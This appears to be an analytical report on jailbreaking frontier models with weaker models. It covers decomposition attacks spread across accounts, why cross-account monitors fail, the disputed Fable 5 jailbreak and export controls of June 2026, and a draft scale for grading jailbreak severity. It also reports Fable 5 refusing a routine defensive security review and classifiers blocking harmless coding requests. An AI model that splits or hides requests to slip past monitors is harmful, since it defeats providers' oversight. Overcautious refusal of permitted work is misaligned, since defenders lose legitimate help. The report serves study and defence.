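Using two models from the same provider also exposes the attacker to that provider. As Russinovich and colleagues point out, a provider generally can't see a weaker model that runs on the attacker's own computer, or the final step in which that model combines the answers. If both models are closed and come from the same provider, the provider receives the whole task through the weak model and the pieces through the strong one. The attacker must also copy the strong model's answers into the weak one, so the same passages should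 appear in the records of both.

In principle, this makes two closed models from the same provider a poor choice for an attacker. Nobody seems to have published a test of how reliably a provider could match the two halves, though. The provider also loses this advantage with a model such as gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI can't observe when it runs on someone else's machine.

### Detecting a divided task

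In a 2025 case that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues recount, attackers used the coding tool Claude Code against about thirty targets. A program outside Claude divided the operation into tasks that looked like ordinary defensive work, and Anthropic identified the misuse only by combining evidence from separate sessions.

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) built a set of questions to measure how hard this kind of detection is. Much as Microsoft later did with its tasks, they kept questions that weak models got wrong, guarded models refused, and strong models without such refusals gave the same answer to. Of 4,800 candidate biology questions, 50 remained.

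Decomposition helped most against the best-guarded model. GPT-5 gave the right answer to 1.3% of the questions when asked directly and to at most 18.7% under any of four ordinary jailbreak methods. When a small Qwen model split up the questions and combined GPT-5's answers, the rate was 50.6%. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of the questions even without a jailbreak, the ordinary jailbreaks did slightly better than decomposition. The questions were multiple choice, so a model could get some right by guessing.

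The researchers then tested whether a detector could tell pieces of refused questions from pieces of acceptable questions on similar subjects. They measured how often it rated a random harmful piece as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.50. A standard safety classifier scored 0.60 on decomposed questions and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on examples of each attack raised the scores to 0.76 and 0.89.

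Detection improved further when the system kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious questions and judged them together. The trained classifier's score rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, but the score of a larger model, Llama 3 70B, rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Recognising a pattern across questions seems to require more ability than judging one question. Detection became less precise when harmful questions were a small part of a user's otherwise ordinary activity.

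A provider can't give a model everyone's whole history, so it needs to find the questions that belong together. Ordinary search tools look for similar wording or subject matter, so they don't help much when the pieces of a task have little in common, like the Spanish river and the hat. Liao and colleagues instead trained a small search model to find questions that serve the same purpose. When they reworded the questions, it placed 64.9% of the related ones among its first ten results, compared with 58.8% for the best other tool, which had more than 25 times as many parameters.

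They then gave each question and its closest matches to a separate model, which judged whether the underlying task was harmful. With one match, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters detected 49.5% of the harmful cases. With five, it detected 76.5%, and 91.2% of the cases it flagged were harmful. The 91.2% figure would be much lower in a real service, where harmful tasks are a far smaller share of the traffic than in the test.

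Similar questions reduced the search model's accuracy more than the number of queries did. Among 50,000 real user queries, its first result belonged to the same task about 96% of the time. This fell to 77% when the researchers added five similar questions with different purposes for each one tested. The method also requires a provider to keep and search its users' past conversations, which raises privacy problems, and it would miss pieces sent through accounts or services the provider can't search.

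### When the requests come from many accounts

Spreading the pieces of a task over several accounts makes detection much harder. In tests by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, a standard monitor that read one conversation at a time caught nearly every divided task kept within a single conversation, but only about a fifth of those spread over separate accounts.

Their alternative scores each request for suspicion and groups similar requests from all accounts. When a group looks suspicious enough, a language model examines it as a whole. This adds almost no delay for about 99% of requests. The researchers tested the new monitor and the standard one on attacks hidden among 100 times as many harmless conversations. With both set to interrupt 1.47% of the harmless conversations, the new monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks, compared with 55% for the standard one.

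This is a modest improvement. An attack counted as caught if the monitor blocked any harmful request in it, even if the attacker had already made progress. A false-alarm rate of 1.47% is also high for a large service. In one of the researchers' examples, with 27,200 harmless conversations and 272 harmful ones, the monitor would interrupt about 400 of the harmless ones. The advantage was larger when attacks made up more of the traffic.

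In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether any monitor can work when the provider can't link an attacker's accounts. They built 91 programming tasks that models refuse as a whole, and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code. They required a monitor to block no more than 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. None of the ten policies they tested stopped the attacks while staying within these limits. On the main test tasks, the best policy within the limits still let 97.6% of attacks succeed on the first attempt.

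Sun and colleagues also proved that a better monitor could not do much more under these conditions. Suppose that for every cheat who sends the newspaper's model a certain clue, ten honest readers send it too, and nothing distinguishes them. The newspaper can be sure of blocking the cheat only if it blocks all eleven. It doesn't have to block every clue in the crossword, since one missing answer spoils the grid, so it should choose the clue that the fewest honest readers ask about. If each piece is requested only once, the best that any monitor can achieve is:

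lowest attack success = 1 − (harmless requests blocked ÷ harmless requests it must block to stop every task)

In the paper's data, stopping every task would require blocking at least 1,998 of the 11,393 harmless requests, or 17.5%. A monitor allowed to block only 1% of harmless requests could block 114. If it stopped every task at the same rate, that rate would be about 6%.

Monitoring works better if ordinary users are recognisable. When harmless requests came from established accounts and attacks from new ones, an ideal monitor could stop every first attempt while blocking about 0.8% of the harmless requests. But attackers can try again after a block. When the monitor could block at most 1% of harmless requests, attack success rose to 37% after two attempts and 92% after sixteen.

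These results differ from the success of monitoring across accounts mainly because the harmless traffic was different. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues hid their attacks among general coding and web tasks, which still differ somewhat from pieces of a cyberattack. Sun and colleagues added harmless requests for exactly the same code and allowed fewer false alarms. When they tested a version of the cross-account monitor, it blocked nothing within their limits. Which result is closer to practice depends largely on how often real users make such matching requests, which is unknown.

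Sun and colleagues gave one monitor perfect information about what each request provided, but it still had to block 22% of the matching harmless requests to stop every attack. A hypothetical monitor with information about who was combining the answers could stop every attack without blocking any harmless requests. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend measures that supply this information or make evasion harder, such as reliable links between accounts, a cost for opening new ones, and limits on what users can do with the answers.

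A closed model from the same provider may supply some of the same information. The proof assumes that the attacker combines the answers somewhere the provider can't see, which isn't true if the provider's own cheaper model combines them. The provider benefits from this only if it monitors that model closely enough to notice the answers being combined.

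## What does the Claude Fable 5 case of June 2026 show?

The best-known claim that a weaker model helped jailbreak a commercial model from the same provider concerns Claude Fable 5. An online jailbreaker made the claim within two days of the model's release, and Anthropic denied it. Three days after the release, the US government restricted the model because of a different jailbreak, reported by researchers at Amazon. Some accounts have since merged the two, but only the jailbreaker's claim involved using one Claude model against another.

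| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| **June 9** | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| **By June 11** | Pliny the Liberator claims to have jailbroken Fable 5 |
| **June 11** | Amazon's chief executive tells the US Treasury Secretary about his researchers' findings |
| **June 12** | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic takes both models offline |
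| **June 26** | The department lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| **June 30** | The government lifts the controls |
| **July 1** | Fable 5 returns |

### The claim that Opus 4.8 helped

Less than three months before releasing the model publicly, Anthropic had considered it so disruptive that no existing safeguards were sufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people to find flaws, and found no universal jailbreak. However, Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the UK's AI Security Institute had made early progress towards one.

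A person already known for jailbreaking AI models under the online name Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 with a method that combined several AI agents and used a jailbroken Opus 4.8. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny posted screenshots as evidence and claimed to have obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. Pliny also published what was supposedly Fable 5's system prompt, the provider's standing instructions to the model.

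Opus 4.8 would have been a sensible choice of helper because it was capable and easier to jailbreak than Fable 5. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, gives figures from 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks and tries its whole collection on each new model. 0DIN found 130 that worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 figure is a minimum because Anthropic took the model offline before 0DIN had finished testing. Hall doesn't say how large the collection was or how dangerous the answers were.

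The same figures are a reason to doubt that Opus 4.8 was essential. If 11 known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on its first day, an experienced jailbreaker might have got similar answers without using a weaker model.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic told SecurityWeek that some of the outputs Pliny posted did not come from Fable 5. Someone could easily misattribute outputs in this way without being dishonest, because Opus 4.8, which Pliny said had helped, also took over when Fable 5's classifiers blocked a request. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, recorded such a switch in a separate log and not in the answer. Someone reading only the answer could therefore credit Fable 5 with text that Opus 4.8 had written. SecurityWeek's article doesn't identify the disputed outputs or the models that produced them.

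According to Anthropic, the outputs that did come from Fable 5 contained only general information that was already public. If so, the user gained nothing dangerous from the stronger model, even if it had first refused to answer. Readers could compare the screenshots with public sources but might still disagree about the result, because a model can make scattered public information more useful by selecting and organising it, and screenshots may leave out the most important parts.

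Anthropic also said that Pliny had not defeated the separate classifiers, which keep working even when the model stops refusing. It described Pliny's approach as coaxing the model to continue despite its refusals, a long-known weakness of nearly all language models. Anthropic therefore accepted that the model's refusals could be overcome, and denied only that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. In its view, a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Under the broader definition, getting past refusal training is enough if the model should have refused.

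The point about classifiers is also stronger for some of Pliny's subjects than for others. No classifier is known to have covered psychological manipulation, so an answer about it could be harmful even if no classifier failed. If Fable 5 did answer a question about cybersecurity, either the classifier was right to allow the exchange or it missed something. Anthropic says that nothing dangerous got through, and that a wider review of recent usage found no successful attempt to obtain genuinely dangerous content.

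The system prompt matters little to the dispute. Anthropic later wrote that it doesn't try to stop Claude from revealing its system prompts, which it publishes itself.

### What outsiders could check

Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* reported that nobody had independently verified Pliny's claim or Anthropic's denial, and that the full technical record was not public. Outsiders could read the posts and try their own prompts, but only Anthropic could search its records to see which model had answered Pliny and whether a classifier had intervened.

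There was also little time to repeat the attempt. Fable 5 went offline on June 12, and Anthropic had added a new classifier by the time the model returned, so a failure in July would not have shown that the method failed in June.

Even a complete record of Pliny's conversations might not settle whether Opus 4.8 mattered. Settling that would require a request that Fable 5 answered with Opus 4.8 involved but refused without it, and that Opus 4.8 could not have answered equally well by itself. Nobody has published such a comparison. It is also unclear what Opus 4.8 contributed, so the case can't be counted as an example of transfer, a handoff or decomposition.

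The claim does show that a skilled jailbreaker thought a weaker model from the same provider was worth using. The experiments with open models and with pairs of models from different companies are much better evidence that such methods can work, although they don't show that this one worked.

### What the Amazon researchers found

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and was among the first companies to get access to Mythos. Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model on open-source code with publicly known security flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in disclosing security flaws, read their unpublished report and described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review. The researchers then got results through what Moussouris considers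 ordinary defensive requests, and did several more steps by hand to produce scripts for testing the repairs.

Anthropic says that Fable 5 found several flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. This may be consistent with Moussouris's description, because a script that tests whether a flaw has been fixed often has to try to trigger it.

No one has suggested that the researchers used a weaker Claude model to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic later tested whether weaker models could produce the same results. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the single exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model. Anthropic mentions Haiku only in connection with the exploit, so the results don't show that Haiku could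 also find all the flaws.

These results support Anthropic's view that the answers Amazon obtained added little to what an attacker could already do. They are weaker evidence about how much the bypass could help an attacker in other cases, because known and planted flaws are often easy to find and so can't show much of the difference between Fable 5 and weaker models. An attacker would have gained far more if the bypass had also worked on an obscure flaw that only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed no capability unique to the model, but its published comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report.

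Anthropic accepts that the researchers got past a safeguard. It describes the behaviour as a borderline case that its classifiers should have blocked out of caution, even though the work was routine and defensive. So Schneier (2026) was right only in a limited sense when he wrote, in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, that someone had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks within days. Nobody has publicly shown that either jailbreak gave access to the abilities that made Mythos dangerous.

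### From Amazon's report to the export controls

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic about the finding first. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and added that he was concerned about the cyber abilities of all the leading models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

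Accounts of June 12 differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and provided no details of the threat. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that Amodei had argued the bypass was narrow.

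The government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without permission, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, gives the legal basis as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities, so it shut off both models for everyone that night. The US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

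The order didn't cover Opus 4.8, which stayed on sale. A user could no longer combine it with Fable 5, but could still use it to find the flaws in Amazon's report.

Amazon's report was probably not the only reason for the controls. Herrera and Nolan cite reporting by The Washington Post that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5's release. Officials had lost trust in Anthropic after it gave more organisations access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecoms company that they suspected of links to China. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of already using the bypass that Amazon found, but said the evidence was unclear. Anthropic said that officials had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

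None of these accounts gives Pliny's post as the cause of the controls, but Hall blames it for them. This makes a disputed claim about a sibling model look far more consequential than it was, because it suggests the government found the claim convincing enough to act on.

### The dispute over the controls

Moussouris called the controls hasty and misguided. Defenders need models that can repair flawed code, explain why the repair matters and write tests to confirm that it worked. She thought removing the behaviour in Amazon's report would inevitably make the model worse at this work. She expected foreign and open-weight models, which US export controls can't reach, to match Fable and Mythos within months.

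She also drew on her experience of negotiating export rules. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement between countries to control exports of weapons and related technology, added rules on "intrusion software". The rules were so broad that they also covered sharing information about security flaws, and winning exemptions for defensive work took years.

Moussouris appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report, but Anthropic had chosen to share it with her, so her account was not a fully independent check. CyberScoop reported that dozens of other security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to Moussouris, they had not read the report. They objected to restricting such tools at all, whatever the report contained.

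Some critics doubted the government's motives or its legal authority. Senator Mark Warner pointed out that the administration had weakened other export controls and was openly hostile to Anthropic. The administration and Anthropic were already in dispute over military use of the company's models, though Sacks denied that this was connected to the order. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal research organisation LawAI, told Fortune that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because the rules it relied on were never designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

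There was still a reasonable case for caution, because Anthropic itself considered the underlying model too dangerous to release to the public without strong safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* argues that if users could easily bypass those safeguards, Fable 5 might pose a risk large enough for governments to intervene if it came from another technology. Officials also could not have known within a day how far the bypass extended, and the few flaws that Amazon had tested were not enough to establish this.

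Anthropic objected that if every company had to recall a model over a narrow jailbreak, almost all new releases would stop. But a government official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because none surpassed the level Mythos had set. On that view, a bypass that would be trivial on a weaker model could justify action on a stronger one, even if both gave identical answers in the first test.

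This argument supports a quick investigation, and perhaps a short pause, more clearly than it supports the government's order. Mythos 5 was available only to vetted partners and had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave those partners little they didn't already have. The order still cut off the partners, along with the defenders using Fable 5 for ordinary work.

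### How Fable 5 returned

After two weeks of talks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on June 26 that its work with the government had "yielded significant progress". According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place, and Mythos 5 became available again to a limited group. The government lifted the remaining controls on the evening of June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

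Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the specific technique in more than 99% of cases, and that the answers in the remaining cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure applies only to that technique, so it doesn't show how the classifier would handle a substantially different approach or whether Pliny's method would still work.

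When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws, so a blocked user might still get much the same answer from the weaker model. This fits Anthropic's aim of withholding capabilities that only Fable 5 had. But the 99% figure measures how often Fable 5 withholds its answer, not how often users go without the information.

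Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. If the 99% figure is right, Anthropic blocked the reported technique, but it acknowledged that the new classifier also stopped a larger number of harmless coding requests. In July Moussouris complained that "trigger-happy guardrails" were still hindering defenders. By September, Anthropic had decided to let users of Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code, which is close to the behaviour that had led to the controls.

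The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, also examined the safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new versions and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, government testers thought highly even of the safeguards in place when their own department restricted the model.

However, only Anthropic's account of this assessment is public. Earlier in June, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety. Outsiders therefore can't see what CAISI tested, how many attempts it made or what reservations it had. Lutnick's decision to lift the controls is consistent with a favourable assessment, but it could also reflect Anthropic's promises during the talks. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that the company agreed to look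 for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

The government's involvement soon extended beyond Anthropic. On June 26 OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, reportedly because of similar concerns about cyberattacks.

### No second withdrawal in July

The record doesn't support the story that Fable 5 was withdrawn again in July, which may have grown out of a pricing change. When Anthropic brought the model back, it said subscriptions would include limited use only until July 7, after which subscribers would have to buy credits. On that day, Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) described the model as "being restricted again", but made clear that this was Anthropic's decision, not another government order. Even under that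 plan, anyone willing to pay for credits could have kept using it.

Anthropic postponed the change after users complained. On July 18, Willison (2026) reported that the company would keep Fable 5 in its Max subscriptions, which cost $100 or $200 a month, but not in its $20 subscription. He attributed the originally planned change to a shortage of computing capacity, not to safety concerns.

Two technical faults may have added to the confusion. On July 17, a 71-minute fault prevented some users from selecting Fable 5, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic resolved another fault on July 21 in less than an hour, according to its own *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists the restoration of access, the August changes in biology safeguards, and the releases of Fable 5.1 and 5.2, but no second withdrawal.

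## How serious is a jailbreak if a weaker model already gives the same answer?

When Anthropic played down Amazon's findings in June 2026, one of its main arguments was that weaker models could reproduce them. On this view, a strong model's answer adds danger only to the extent that it gives an attacker more than they could get elsewhere.

Comparing a jailbroken model's answer with a weaker model's measures what the jailbreak adds, which can differ from how much harm the answer could do. Instructions for a destructive cyberattack are just as destructive when five models will give them. If only one of the five is fixed, an attacker can still use the other four, so the comparison helps estimate what a fix would achieve, though it is a poor measure of how safe the five models are together.

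### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic outlined a framework for grading jailbreaks when it announced Fable 5's return. There was no agreed way for companies to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, or for governments to decide when to step in. Anthropic was drafting the framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected organisations access to Mythos.

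A fuller draft from Anthropic followed once the model was back on sale. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
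| **Capability gain** | Existing tools already do as much | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| **Breadth** | The technique works on a single security flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| **Ease of weaponization** | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| **Discoverability** | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is already public |

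Capability gain is about expertise in cybersecurity, while ease of weaponization is about skill with language models. A jailbreak could therefore help experts a great deal and still be very awkward to use.

The assessor adds up the four scores to get an initial level, unless capability gain is zero, in which case the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. The other three axes describe how widely and how quickly the gain could spread, so they matter little when there is no gain. Without this rule, an easy and well-known jailbreak could get a high total even if it gave attackers nothing new.

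Assessors may use their judgement to raise the initial level, but not to lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it. The jailbreak may have produced something severe enough on its own to need a response, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software that few people could have found. It may exploit something so basic to the model that a fix will take a long time. Or it may combine with other unfixed jailbreaks to create a much greater risk. The draft doesn't make clear whether assessors may also raise the level when a zero for capability gain has ended the scoring.

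The severity level would affect how fast Anthropic responds. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start adding preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It may still act on a jailbreak with a low level, since it trained a new classifier against Amazon's technique even though it considered the behaviour routine.

### The same flaw in 2021 and today

Log4Shell is a flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used in a vast number of programs. It became public in December 2021. Anthropic gives three hypothetical examples in which a jailbroken model finds the flaw.

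Two of the examples take place in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found Log4Shell then, so the jailbreak counts as more severe. The third takes place today, when the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it. The capability gain is zero, so the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing in all three examples.

Log4Shell is an easy case because attackers can now find the flaw without a jailbreak, and defenders have known about it since 2021 and have had time to repair their systems. When a weaker model becomes able to find a flaw, attackers no longer need a jailbreak to find it, but defenders are no more likely to know about it or to have repaired their systems.

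Suppose a weaker model could find a serious flaw in a hospital's software, but nobody has used it to look. An attacker then finds the flaw with a jailbroken Fable 5. By Anthropic's measure, the jailbreak added nothing because the attacker could have used the weaker model, but the hospital is still in danger. Anthropic's first reason for raising a level doesn't clearly apply either, because a flaw that a weaker model can find is not difficult to discover. An assessor could give the jailbreak CJS-0 and still have good reason to warn the hospital immediately.

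### A baseline that the provider helps to set

Anthropic counts weaker AI models among an attacker's existing tools, so a provider's own weaker models help set the baseline for measuring how much capability a jailbreak of its strongest model adds. If the provider releases a weaker model that is better at hacking than its earlier ones, later jailbreaks of the strongest model will tend to score lower.

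Comparing each new model with its predecessor could hide a gradual increase in danger. If a provider released five models, each slightly more capable than the last, a jailbreak of each one might score low even though the total help available to attackers had risen a lot. The scale would not show that increase because it grades each jailbreak separately and does not track changes across releases.

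The best reply is that the lower scores are accurate, because attackers have the cheap model once it is on sale. A company that ignored this would spend time fixing bypasses that make little difference. The release of the cheap model is the decision to question, and a provider should assess it separately. A provider also controls only part of the baseline. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that reproduced Amazon's findings, comes from another company, and anyone can download it.

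This reply works well for deciding what to fix first, but less well if a provider uses a low score to reassure a government about its safeguards. The score may be low only because the provider's other models already give similar help.

The same comparison affects what Fable 5 blocks in ordinary use. Anthropic aims to stop the model from finding flaws "not easily found by other widely available models", and treats finding the rest as low-risk. As those models improve, more flaws will count as low-risk. The distinction is hard to apply to a request because nobody knows how difficult a flaw is to find until someone has found it. That is probably one reason Anthropic needs a wide safety margin.

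It is also unclear whether the baseline should include answers that weaker models give only after a jailbreak. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports tests of what it would cost to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300.

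Counting a jailbroken Gemini as an existing tool would let Google's weaker safeguards lower the measured severity of jailbreaks at every other company. But if it isn't counted, the scale overstates what an attacker with $300 would gain from jailbreaking Fable 5. A reasonable compromise would be to count such models but account for the cost and effort of jailbreaking them.

### How much one matching answer proves

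Two models can do equally well on one task and very differently on another. In Anthropic's tests on open-source software, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 found flaws about equally often, but Mythos 5.1 took control of far more programs. Someone who demonstrated a jailbreak of Mythos 5.1 only by finding flaws might conclude that the jailbreak added nothing to what Opus 5 can already do.

A few matching results are weak evidence even for a single kind of task. A weaker model that misses 45% of flaws would still find five out of five about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The flaws in a demonstration are also rarely a random sample. Researchers often choose ones they already know about, as Amazon's did, so they can check the answers.

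Anthropic rates the capability gain lower if a jailbroken model produces many wrong results that only an expert could sort from the right ones. The same standard should apply to the weaker model. If its output lists the real flaw among fifty false alarms, it has not matched a model whose output lists only the real flaw.

Anthropic's draft partly deals with these problems through the breadth axis, which gives a higher score to a technique that works on many targets. Breadth also matters because an attack may need several steps, and a broader technique is more likely to cover them all. However, an assessor who gives a zero for capability gain never reaches the breadth axis. A broad jailbreak first demonstrated on an easy flaw could therefore get CJS-0 before anyone had checked its breadth.

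Assessors could avoid this by scoring everything the technique can unlock, not just the first answer it produced. But the Log4Shell examples each score a single finding, so a reader of the draft could easily do the same. Before giving a zero, an assessor could try the technique on tasks that the weaker models fail, which would be much more informative than another answer those models can easily match. For the cybersecurity tests in *Divide, Consult, Conquer*, Russinovich and colleagues likewise kept only tasks that the weaker model had failed on its own.

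### When the answer is harmless

A jailbreak can also matter when its output so far has been harmless, because an attacker may be able to develop it further. At the end of June, Anthropic considered all the reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 minor, meaning that they had reached only the safety margin, or at most ambiguous behaviour, and not the harmful behaviour the classifiers exist to block.

A limited jailbreak can later be extended to do more. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, describes work by the UK's AI Security Institute on Fable 5. Within hours, the institute had a jailbreak that worked in conversations with a single exchange, and within days it had extended the jailbreak to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. A severity score based on the first version would have been out of date within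 days.

Attackers may also have reasons to hide how strong a technique is. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that strong jailbreaks are valuable to attackers but lose value with use, partly because safeguards improve. An attacker might therefore test a new technique on a harmless request and save it for later. They could also keep a technique that gets nothing new from today's model and try it on the provider's next, more capable one.

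Still, a company can't treat every harmless bypass as a potential disaster. Anthropic expects to see many minor jailbreaks, and most may never lead to anything worse. Assessors can raise the severity level for exceptions, such as jailbreaks that exploit a weakness that will take a long time to fix. But they have to be willing to do so, and a company grading a jailbreak of its own model has an interest in a low score.

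### Who should do the scoring?

Outside researchers already complain about how companies grade their reports. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave says that AI companies listened to his organisation, FAR.AI, but disputed the severity of its findings, set their own timetables for improving safeguards and didn't guarantee that they would act. A published severity scale would at least let researchers point to the score they think is wrong.

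Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* welcomes Anthropic's four criteria as a starting point but doubts that people will trust a scale run by the companies whose models it grades. The newsletter would prefer a scale run by an independent body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit that is developing its own scoring system for AI. The article's author helped found that project and admits to bias. Anthropic is also represented among the project's founding members.

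Resilient Cyber also draws a lesson from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and served as a model for Anthropic's scale. CVSS gave organisations a shared way to describe severity, but many relied on the scores alone to decide what to fix, without checking whether attackers were using a flaw or could reach it. A jailbreak score could mislead in the same way, because the same technique is far more dangerous against a model that can control a company's live systems than against a customer-service chatbot, and none of Anthropic's four axes measures that difference.

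0DIN, the company that pays researchers for jailbreaks, scores them from 0 to 10 in its *Jailbreak Evaluation*. Up to four of the points depend on how many models and vendors a jailbreak affects. A jailbreak that gets the same dangerous answer from a weaker model as from a stronger one therefore gains points from 0DIN, while on Anthropic's scale it may drop to zero. 0DIN's score reflects how much of the industry has something to fix, while Anthropic's reflects how much an attacker gains from one more jailbroken model.

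CNAS proposes that two US government agencies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, assess each reported jailbreak by reproducing it, trying variations and testing it on models from across the industry. This would address two of the main weaknesses in Anthropic's approach, since the provider would no longer choose the comparison and the assessors would look beyond the first demonstration. The agencies would judge how universal the jailbreak is, how dangerous the material it unlocks is, how many people could obtain it, and whether it works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task by an agent. They would also consider whether the same capabilities are already available elsewhere, but CNAS doesn't propose stopping the assessment if they are.

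The industry has moved towards something like Anthropic's version. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Frontier ModelForum, a non-profit supported by AI developers, proposed a rating system similar to CVSS. Its criteria are capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's four axes. In June, the Forum's executive director listed its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). If all six adopted the system, they could compare jailbreaks in the same terms, but they would be grading jailbreaks of their own models on a scale designed by their own organisation. No government appears to have adopted either the Forum's proposal or Anthropic's draft.

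## How do providers defend a whole family of models, and at what cost?

Anthropic's severity scale applies only after someone has found a jailbreak. A provider's other defences work earlier, by stopping the attempt, limiting what it yields or catching the person behind it. Anthropic, which has described its defences in the most detail, combines several imperfect layers so that an attacker who gets past one still has to get past the others. Engineers call this defence in depth.

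This helps less when the layers fail on the same attempts. Suppose the newspaper's large model reveals the crossword solution in 10% of attempts to get it, and a separate classifier misses 10% of attempts. If the failures are independent, 1% of attempts get past both. If every story that gets past the model also gets past the classifier, 10% of attempts still succeed.

### What each layer can stop

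Anthropic doesn't sort its layers by the route an attacker takes, but their design suggests where each should help:

| Layer | Transfer | Handoff | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refusal training** | Helps if it covers that kind of jailbreak | Helps if the model can refuse after apparent agreement | Hardly helps |
| **Classifier** | Helps unless the same prompt fools it too | Helps if it reads the whole conversation | Hardly helps if it judges one request at a time |
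| **Safety margin** | Catches some disguised requests | Catches some ambiguous follow-ups | Catches pieces on sensitive subjects |
| **Later review of traffic** | May reveal the search for a jailbreak | May reveal the earlier harmful answer | Has the best chance of connecting the pieces |

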